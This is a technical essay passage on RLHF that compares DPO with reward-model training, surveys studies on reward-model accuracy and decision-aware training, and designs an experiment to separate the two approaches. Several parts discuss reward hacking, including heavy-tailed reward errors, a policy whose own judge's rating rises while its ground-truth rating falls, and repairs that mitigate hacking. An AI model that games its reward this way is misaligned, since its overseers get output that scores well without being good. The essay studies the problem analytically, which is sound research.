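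Fresh data does not reliably fix DPO. Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy, and Shi and colleagues construct a case in which it beats both ordinary DPO and two-stage training even though the reward and policy families are both limited. With A, B and C, online DPO does worse, as the earlier refitting on the policy's own outputs did, and reaches a true value of only −0.94. Shi and colleagues also study a sampler called PILAF, which favors pairs whose winner the policy already implies with near certainty. This roughly cancels the flattening by $\sigma$ unless rewards differ widely. With A, B and C, DPO with PILAF would settle at $\theta \approx 0.34$, with a true value of about −0.86. They prove that even with this sampler, DPO can do worse than two-stage training when only the policy family is limited.

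It is hard to say which family is more limited in practice. InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion, which suggests the reward model. But the policy has a harder function to represent. A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a policy writes one token, or word fragment, at a time and has to anticipate what could follow. Its ideal preference $q^*$ for a token $y_t$ that does not end the answer satisfies

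$$q^*(y_t) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(s)/\beta}\big],$$

where $s$ is the next token. Even if the reward depends only on whether the last line of a proof is correct, the policy needs to know which opening words tend to lead to a correct last line.

### Limited data and small experiments

DPO's harder target can also make it need more data, even if both families contain the truth. Shi and colleagues analyze two-token answers where the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. An estimator that selects a few relevant features can learn the reward from $n$ comparisons with a squared error of about $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, because its target mixes the reward with the likely continuations and so depends on many features.

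The practical advantage may be modest. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2 to 7.5 percent of a reward model's features were enough. At 5 percent of 4,096 features, $k\log d$ is about 1,700, so the error would be 2.4 times smaller, ignoring constants. Achieving this rate also requires searching over sets of features, which is impractical when $d$ is large. An efficient estimator has a guaranteed error of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least on the order of $d^2$, where the efficient estimator's guarantee is no better than DPO's bound. The theorem gives a plausible reason to keep a reward model, but it does not show that a practical method would benefit.

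Their experiments give some direct evidence. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on prompts about safety and used another model's harmlessness score as the ground-truth reward. They limited the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

Two-stage training did better than online DPO when the reward was correct and the policy was limited. Online DPO did better when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was also limited. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implied reward when data were scarce.

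These results fit the theory, but the setup favored two-stage training in one test and DPO in the others. In the test with the correct reward, two-stage training used the ground-truth scorer itself, so it didn't have to learn a reward model. In the tests with a limited reward model, DPO used the scorer's exact preference probabilities on fresh outputs, while the reward model learned from a fixed dataset. DPO's lead in those tests may come partly from better information.

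### What a limited policy does to the implied reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine the case of a limited policy family more closely. A policy with $d$ parameters can express only a $d$-dimensional set of implied rewards, while the true reward can have a separate value for every prompt and response. They prove that, with unlimited data, DPO picks the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones:

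$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{r^*}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implied rewards, $P_r$ is the Bradley-Terry probability under $r$, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons of each pair. If the true reward lies outside $\mathcal{R}$, the result depends on which pairs the developer collected.

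In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta = 0$ the policy is uniform and earns 2 on average. At $\beta = 1$, the outcomes are as follows:

- **Nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3.** Response 1 is one point better than response 3, so DPO sets $\theta = 1$. The policy now produces response 2, the best one, only 9 percent of the time, and the average reward falls to 1.85.
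- **Nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 2.** DPO sets $\theta = -0.5$ and the average rises to 2.20.
- **Two-stage training learns the correct reward.** The policy reaches $\theta \approx -1$ and an average of 2.42, whichever pairs are common, as long as the comparisons link all three responses.

The calculation assumes unlimited data and an exact solution, so neither noise nor a weak optimizer causes the harm in the first case. A different mix of comparisons would help, but more of the same kind would not.

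Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an extra adjustable number $\delta$, which the loss adds to the implied reward. Left free, these numbers could explain the comparisons without any change in the policy. AuxDPO therefore penalizes them unless

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big] = 0,$$

with the gradient taken at the reference policy. Numbers that satisfy this condition describe the part of the reward that the policy cannot act on, at least for small changes.

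In the example, the condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same $\delta$. The true rewards then split into $\delta = (2.5,\, 2.5,\, 1)$ and an implied reward of $(-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0)$. This gives $\theta = -0.5/\beta$ for any mix of comparisons that links the three responses, which removes the preference reversal. But AuxDPO closely matches two-stage training only when a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference. At $\beta = 1$, it reaches $\theta = -0.5$, halfway to the two-stage result.

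They tested AuxDPO on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of difficult multiple-choice questions in the MMLU-Pro set that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. IPO and DPOP are other variants of DPO.

| Method | Trained on general preference data | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
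| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Training on general preferences with DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, from 55.9 to 52.4 percent in biology and from 27.3 to 23.6 percent in law, while AuxDPO raised it to 75.1 and 34.5 percent. AuxDPO also clearly outperformed DPO when only the last layer or a small add-on was trainable, as one would expect if a limited policy family is the problem.

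But the largest gains in the table come from moving between datasets, which the theory does not cover, and the extra numbers may help for some other reason. The comparison also leaves out two-stage training, the method AuxDPO is meant to imitate, so it shows that DPO can be improved but not that the improved version makes a reward model unnecessary.

### What a separate reward model is for

Whether to drop the reward model depends more on whether the reward family or the policy family is more restrictive. Knowing only that something is misspecified is not enough to decide. A developer with a rich policy and a crude reward model has good reason to drop the reward model. There is good reason to keep it if the developer can train only a small part of the policy.

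A separate reward model also has uses beyond training one policy. It can score new outputs without new human judgments. Best-of-N sampling requires such scores, and they let an optimizer learn from far more outputs than people could rate. DPO's implied reward can score outputs too, though Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that it learns less from small datasets than a separate reward model does. A reward model from decision-aware training can still score new outputs, as long as they resemble those of the evaluated policies.

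Developers can also reuse a reward model to train the next language model, or to select answers from a system they cannot retrain. Decision-aware training weakens this advantage because it fits the scores to one set of options and one optimizer.

A decision-aware reward model is also harder to inspect. Developers can compare a fit-first model's scores with human judgments, and a disagreement points to an error that an optimizer might exploit. In the toy case of short, medium and long answers, however, the system behaved better because the reward model misranked the most common pair, so disagreement with people is no longer a sign that something is wrong. A developer could keep a fit-first model for inspection and use a decision-aware one only for training, but the inspected model would not be the one shaping the system's behavior.

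## What experiments show and what would decide the question

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks the way people do. In theory, accuracy guarantees very little about how well the trained system behaves, and in experiments it predicts behavior well for some optimizers and badly for others. If accuracy predicted behavior reliably, fit-first training would be good enough, and decision-aware training would mostly add work.

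### Why a small error allows a large regret

Suppose the true rewards run from 0 to 1, and a developer measures a reward model's average error on a dataset in which output $y$ has a share $D(y)$:

$$E = \sum_y D(y)\,\big|r_\theta(y)-r^*(y)\big|.$$

Suppose a reward model is right about every output except $z$, which is worth 0 but scores slightly more than 1. An optimizer that picks the highest score will always produce $z$, so its regret will be 1, the largest possible. Yet the reward model's average error is only about $D(z)$, the fraction of the data that is $z$, which could be a billionth.

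A low enough error does guarantee a low regret. Write $\hat y$ for the output the optimizer picks and $y^*$ for the best one. Because $\hat y$ scores at least as high as $y^*$, the regret cannot exceed the sum of the errors on these two outputs:

$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(\hat y) \;\le\; \big|r_\theta(y^*)-r^*(y^*)\big| + \big|r_\theta(\hat y)-r^*(\hat y)\big| \;\le\; \frac{E}{d_{\min}},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest share that any output has in the data. This is useful when there are ten options. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{500}$ different answers of 100 tokens, so $E$ would have to be below $10^{-500}$ for the bound to rule anything out.

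A KL penalty does not remove the problem unless the scores are also bounded. Suppose the reference policy produces an output $z$ one time in a million, the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.1, and the developer measures the reward model's error on the reference policy's outputs. If $z$ scores 2.84, the average error is under three millionths, but the trained policy produces $z$ at least 99 percent of the time. If the developer caps all scores at 1, the trained policy produces $z$ less than about 2 percent of the time.

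Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about heavy-tailed scores, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. With such scores, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays arbitrarily small. Suppose the chance that the error in a score exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$. The reference policy then produces an error above 10,000 once in 100 million outputs. Raising that rate to once in a thousand requires a KL divergence of only about 0.01, but it raises the average score by at least 10 points. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by less than 0.15 points.

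Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, whose scores seemed to be light-tailed. They also prove that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty can raise the true reward without limit, but the proof assumes that the errors are independent of the true reward, and they doubt that this holds in practice. Like the other results here, the heavy-tailed theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but only experiments can show whether training finds it.

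### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Shang and colleagues also tested whether their distinction between harmful, benign and beneficial reward errors improves prediction. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. Their adjusted measure of accuracy does not penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected output scores below the language model's current average, because policy gradient training rarely makes such outputs more likely.

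The adjusted measure usually predicted the rise in ground-truth reward better than plain accuracy, and using it to pick a reward model usually lost less of the possible improvement. But the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to outputs the language model was likely to produce did not consistently help. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8, so any single correlation is weak evidence. The pattern is more convincing because it recurred with other prompts, another ground truth and a GPT model as the judge.

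Part of the explanation is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with reward models trained on different mixtures of data. Another reward model ranked everything correctly but gave scores that were close together. The table shows the variance of each reward model's scores across the language model's own outputs, after adjusting all reward models to a common scale.

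| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy, own outputs | Accuracy, other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on them | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on none of them | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in ground-truth reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise when measured on the language model's own outputs and −0.51 when measured on other outputs. The negative signs are partly due to the design, since one of only six reward models was built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

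For the first few passes, training on some of the learned reward models worked better than training on the ground truth. With longer training, their benefit leveled off sooner than the ground truth's and could reverse. Variance therefore predicts how fast a policy improves better than it predicts how good the policy becomes. It should matter a great deal to a developer who can train only briefly, which supports judging a reward model together with its optimizer.

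How much a reward model's accuracy matters also depends on the optimizer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored reward models on whether they could pick the one correct answer out of four. When 113 of these models each chose the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the chosen answers did. A high correlation is expected here, because a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. The models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

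The same benchmark was a poor guide to training with policy gradients, although it was a good guide to selecting answers. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train a language model that initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60, while very weak ones gave worse results. Several top-scoring reward models also did much worse, because they were built on a different base model from the policy or had learned from different prompts.

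### Evidence in favor of accuracy

The best evidence that fit matters comes from the study that used the most human judgment. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and its copy of Llama learned from the resulting pairs through direct preference optimization. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models blind, casting 12,190 votes over six days.

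Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy at predicting earlier Chatbot Arena votes was the best predictor of how well the model trained with it performed. The correlation was about 0.8 when they gave the most weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. Shang and colleagues found accuracy to be a much weaker predictor. The choice of pairs used to measure accuracy seems to matter, since scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with performance in the Frick study. Size did not predict performance there either, as the reward model with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-rated of the nine policies.

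There are two reasons for caution about the figure of 0.8. First, the study examined many measures, and the highest of many correlations across nine points tends to overstate the true relationship. Second, the accuracy test and the final test both used votes from the same website, so if voters favor an answer for the wrong reasons, both measures will contain the mistake. The result still shows that a reward model that predicts these voters well can train a system they like, so developers who want a system that wins such votes have a good reason to start with fit.

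### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models used as reward models to judge which of two stories is better. "Answer-Only" judges give a verdict immediately, while "Thinking" judges reason first. For the ground truth, the researchers used a larger judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes for short stories. They rated the trained policies on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

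Thinking judges agreed with the ground truth more often than Answer-Only judges at every size tested. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, training with the Answer-Only judge produced a policy with a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. In a separate test of Thinking judges from different stages of training, a judge that was 79.2 percent accurate produced a better policy than a later version that was 82.3 percent accurate.

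They also compared judges trained for the task with off-the-shelf ones. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the Elo ratings were as follows:

| Thinking judge | Peak | Step 450 | Step 460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | 803 | 577 | 501 |
| Off the shelf | 542 | 414 | 542 |

The trained judge has by far the higher peak, but the order at matched steps reverses within ten steps. Comparing the judges therefore requires both their peaks and their ratings at the last shared step. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its ground-truth rating fell from 803 to 501. For Answer-Only judges, training helped throughout, with a peak of 961 compared with 476 without training.

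These ratings reflect the 32-billion-parameter judge's preferences more than the quality of the writing. That judge is an Answer-Only model from the same family as the others, so it may share the preferences of the Answer-Only judges. When another language model compared the best policies of each kind, it preferred the Answer-Only policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. Reliably detecting a true preference of 55 percent would take about 780 comparisons. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy began with the same line, which most readers would consider a flaw.

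Choosing among judges from different stages of training by the policy each one produces is a simple case of decision-aware training, in which the only parameter is the number of training steps. It requires no gradients through the policy, and here it beat choosing the judge that fit the data best.

### Studies that come closer to a direct comparison

Experiments on reward models have so far compared finished models. They show that a better-fitting model does not always induce better behavior, so decision-aware training could help, but they do not test whether it does. Kang and colleagues did compare training for fit with decision-aware training in robot experiments, but their models predicted video, and a simulator supplied the correct outcome.

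Several studies change what the reward model learns from and then evaluate the trained policy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a reward model trained with natural language feedback against one trained only on outcomes. The policy trained with the first did better by an average of 12.9 percentage points across four language-model judges and gave shorter answers. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model as the policy changes, treating each new policy's answers as better than the previous policy's. The final policy had a win rate of 54.1 percent against a GPT-4 model, compared with 47.2 percent for repeated direct preference optimization. But Mutual-Taught has no independent measure of behavior. If the policy gets worse by exploiting an error in the reward model, the reward model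 will learn that the worse answers are better, unless a filter based on its own earlier scores removes them.

The closest of these studies is by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start with a flawed reward that a person wrote and learn a correction $g$:

$$\hat r = r_{\text{proxy}} + g.$$

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and simulated people compare its behavior with that of a reference policy. The core of the loss is still the likelihood of these people's choices, but the loss also penalizes corrections where the original, written reward already ranked the pair correctly. It favors lowering the score of the worse behavior over raising the score of the better one where that reward ranked the pair wrongly. Measured against a hidden ground truth, this method matched or outperformed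 methods that learned a reward from scratch, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons. The advantage may come from the written reward, the choice of comparisons or the extra penalties.

The same is true of the bilevel methods for RLHF, including *PARL* and that of Yang and colleagues. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds in Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an approximate bilevel method beat PEBBLE, a standard way of learning rewards from preferences, on two benchmarks. But that method also scores the reward by how well it predicts preferences. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does use behavior. It tries different weights for spreading a language model's reward over the words of an answer, trains a policy with each, and searches for the weights whose policies earn the most reward on held-out prompts. This method chooses a few weights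 rather than a whole reward model, and it relies on the validation reward being right.

### An experiment that would separate the two objectives

A fair test needs a ground truth that the experimenters control and the learners never see. One way to build it is to mix two scorers:

$$r^*_\lambda(x,y) = (1-\lambda)\,a(x,y) + \lambda\, b(x,y).$$

Let $a$ be a network with the same design as the reward models under test, and let $b$ depend on something they cannot represent, such as whether a program passes hidden checks. At $\lambda = 0$, the reward models can represent the true reward, so fit-first training should do better once there is enough data. Raising $\lambda$ gradually increases the misspecification, as in the inventory simulations of Elmachtoub and colleagues.

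All methods would receive the same number of comparisons, the same number of judgments on new outputs, and the same computing budget. They would differ in how they use them:

| Method | Comparisons | Judgments on new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit-first | Fit the reward model | Add to the data and refit |
| Fit and select | Fit many reward models | Keep the one whose policy does best |
| Decision-aware | Fit a starting point | Adjust the reward model to improve the policy |
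| Mixed | Keep in the loss throughout | Adjust the reward model to improve the policy |
| Direct | Train the policy by direct preference optimization | Train the policy on the judgments |

The fit-first method needs the new judgments too, because otherwise decision-aware training could win through better data rather than through its loss. In the earlier example with actions A and B, suppose the lopsided data consist of 80 ratings of A and 20 of B. If an outer evaluation adds 50 ratings of each, plain least squares is enough to make the system choose correctly, without the new loss.

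Suppose each method can use 50,000 judgments on new outputs. At the earlier figure of about 1,600 ratings per policy, the selection method could evaluate about 30 candidates. The decision-aware method could take 100 outer steps with 500 judgments per step. It would also use more computing time, so the other methods could use the difference for longer training or more candidates. Another version of the experiment should let the fit-first method use a larger reward model, which a developer with spare computing power would probably try first.

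Four things need to vary:

- **The size of the misspecification.** This means at least three values of $\lambda$, including zero.
- **Its kind.** Besides a family that is too small, simulated people could judge half-finished answers by how promising they look while the reward model treats the judgments as verdicts on the text so far. In a third version, a rare phrase could add a huge fixed amount to the score, which would produce the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues warn about.
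- **The amount of data.** The theory predicts that fit-first training does relatively better with little of it, so the range should run from about 1,000 comparisons to 100,000.
- **The error in the outer signal.** Random noise mostly averages out. A judge that systematically overrates long or confident answers is the more important case.

Testing every combination of four factors at three levels each would take 81 settings. Changing one factor at a time from a central setting takes only nine, so testing five methods with five random seeds each would require 225 training runs. This design would miss some interactions between factors, but it is feasible with small language models. Repeating each run matters more than adding settings, given how much the Elo ratings above changed in ten steps.

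Experimenters should first use each reward model to train a policy with its intended optimizer. They should then test it under conditions it was not designed for: best-of-N sampling with up to a thousand samples, a policy from another model family, a KL penalty one tenth as strong, and types of prompts not used in training any of the methods. They should measure the true reward throughout training, not only at the end, and report the worst outputs.

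### Estimating the decision gap

The decision gap $\delta$ is defined for unlimited data, but an experiment can estimate it from finite samples. The regret of the best possible policy cancels when one method's regret is subtracted from another's, so the experimenters do not need to find that policy. They only need the difference in true value,

$$G(n) = V(\pi_{\text{dec}}) - V(\pi_{\text{fit}}) \approx \delta + \frac{c}{n},$$

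where $n$ is the amount of data, with comparisons and outer judgments growing together, and $c$ is an unknown constant. Doubling the data then gives

$$\delta \approx 2\,G(2n) - G(n).$$

In the earlier illustration with $\delta = 0.01$, decision-aware training was ahead by 0.0070 at 1,000 observations and would be ahead by 0.0085 at 2,000. The formula gives the correct value, $2(0.0085) - 0.0070 = 0.0100$. A third sample size would test whether the error shrinks as $1/n$.

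This estimate has a standard error about 2.2 times that of a single difference. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, estimating $\delta$ with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 25,000 scored outputs per policy, plus enough repeated runs to average out differences between runs. A simulated ground truth can easily supply that many scores. The scores must come from fresh prompts, or the estimate will count it as an improvement when the decision-aware method exploits chance errors in the judgments it trained on.

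Decision-aware training may also stop at a poor solution. With unlimited data and a well-fitted comparison model, the measured difference would then be smaller than the true $\delta$. A large estimate would therefore be good evidence that the gap is real, while a small one could mean either that there is little to gain or that training missed a better solution. Repeating the training from several starting points would help to tell these apart.

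A developer without a hidden ground truth can run a cruder version of the experiment. They could train a policy on each of several variants of a fit-first reward model, use half of the human judgments to choose the best policy, and use the other half to measure how much better it is than the policy trained on the original model. That improvement is a rough lower bound on $\delta$ as the judges see it.

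### What each result would support

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Decision-aware training wins even when fit-first training gets the same judgments | Changing the loss |
| The lead disappears once fit-first training gets those judgments | Collecting better data and keeping the usual loss |
| Fit and select does as well as decision-aware training | Using behavior for evaluation only |
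| Direct training does at least as well, including on new prompts | Dropping the reward model |
| The lead reverses under a stronger optimizer or on new prompts | The objection that the advantage is tied to one decision class |
| The lead shrinks to nothing as reward models grow | Treating decision-aware training as a remedy for small models |

The first result would be most persuasive at moderate values of $\lambda$ and with a slightly biased judge, since those conditions resemble practice. If the win required severe misspecification and a perfect judge, it would mainly confirm what the inventory simulations already showed.

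A reversal alone would not settle the question, because its importance depends on how often conditions change. If decision-aware training gains $g$ under the original conditions and loses $l$ under the new ones, it is better on average when the new conditions make up less than $g/(g+l)$ of cases. In the shortest-path problem of Lee and colleagues, the best decision-aware method gained 11.2 points before the roads changed direction and lost 7.4 points afterwards, so it would have been better on average unless more than 60 percent of trips came after the change. This calculation is not useful if one of the new cases is catastrophic.

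On the evidence so far, fit and select may be the strongest method. It produced a better judge in the story-writing experiments, it needs no gradient through the policy, and the candidate reward models can still be inspected. But selection is limited to the reward models that fitting produces. If every well-fitted reward model shares the same harmful error, as in the toy case of short, medium and long answers, selection cannot remove it.

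### Simulated judges and real people

Simulating the ground truth makes the experiment possible but may also make it too easy. ArmoRM and the story judge are neural networks, and another network can probably imitate them better than it can imitate human values, which would make $\delta$ look too small. Simulated people also tend to be simpler than real ones. The choices in the reward-repair experiments follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the learner cannot misinterpret them, and they come from a single scorer, so they don't reflect the disagreement found in a population.

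The experiment can also err in the other direction, recording an improvement when a policy finds answers that the simulated ground truth scores too highly. The repeated opening line in the stories looks like a case of this. Using several ground truths from unrelated model families would expose some of these errors. Programming tasks with hidden tests are better still, because the tests check directly whether the code works, though they cover only a small part of what people want.

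The obvious next step is to compare policies by human vote, as Frick and colleagues did. With about 2,000 comparisons per model, they could rate each policy to within about 10 Elo points, precise enough to detect a win rate of roughly 53 percent. A similar test could rank policies from all five methods. But voters judge an answer within moments of reading it, so a decision-aware method whose outer signal is the same kind of vote should do well on that test even if it has only learned to impress people.

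Outcomes measured later would be harder to fake. Developers could randomly assign users to policies trained by different methods, then test a month later whether those users can solve the same kind of problem without help. If 60 percent of users succeed with one policy and 62 percent with another, detecting the difference would take about 9,300 users per group. A company with millions of users could run such a trial once to compare finished systems.

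Such a trial would also test the quicker signals. If the methods that win the most immediate votes also lead to the best results a month later, developers can train on votes with more confidence. If the rankings differ, the later outcomes would show which kinds of answer voters had overrated. Rare harms would remain hard to detect. Even if none of 9,300 users came to serious harm, the risk could still be about one in 3,100, so experimenters would need to search deliberately for dangerous behavior before releasing any of these systems to the public.
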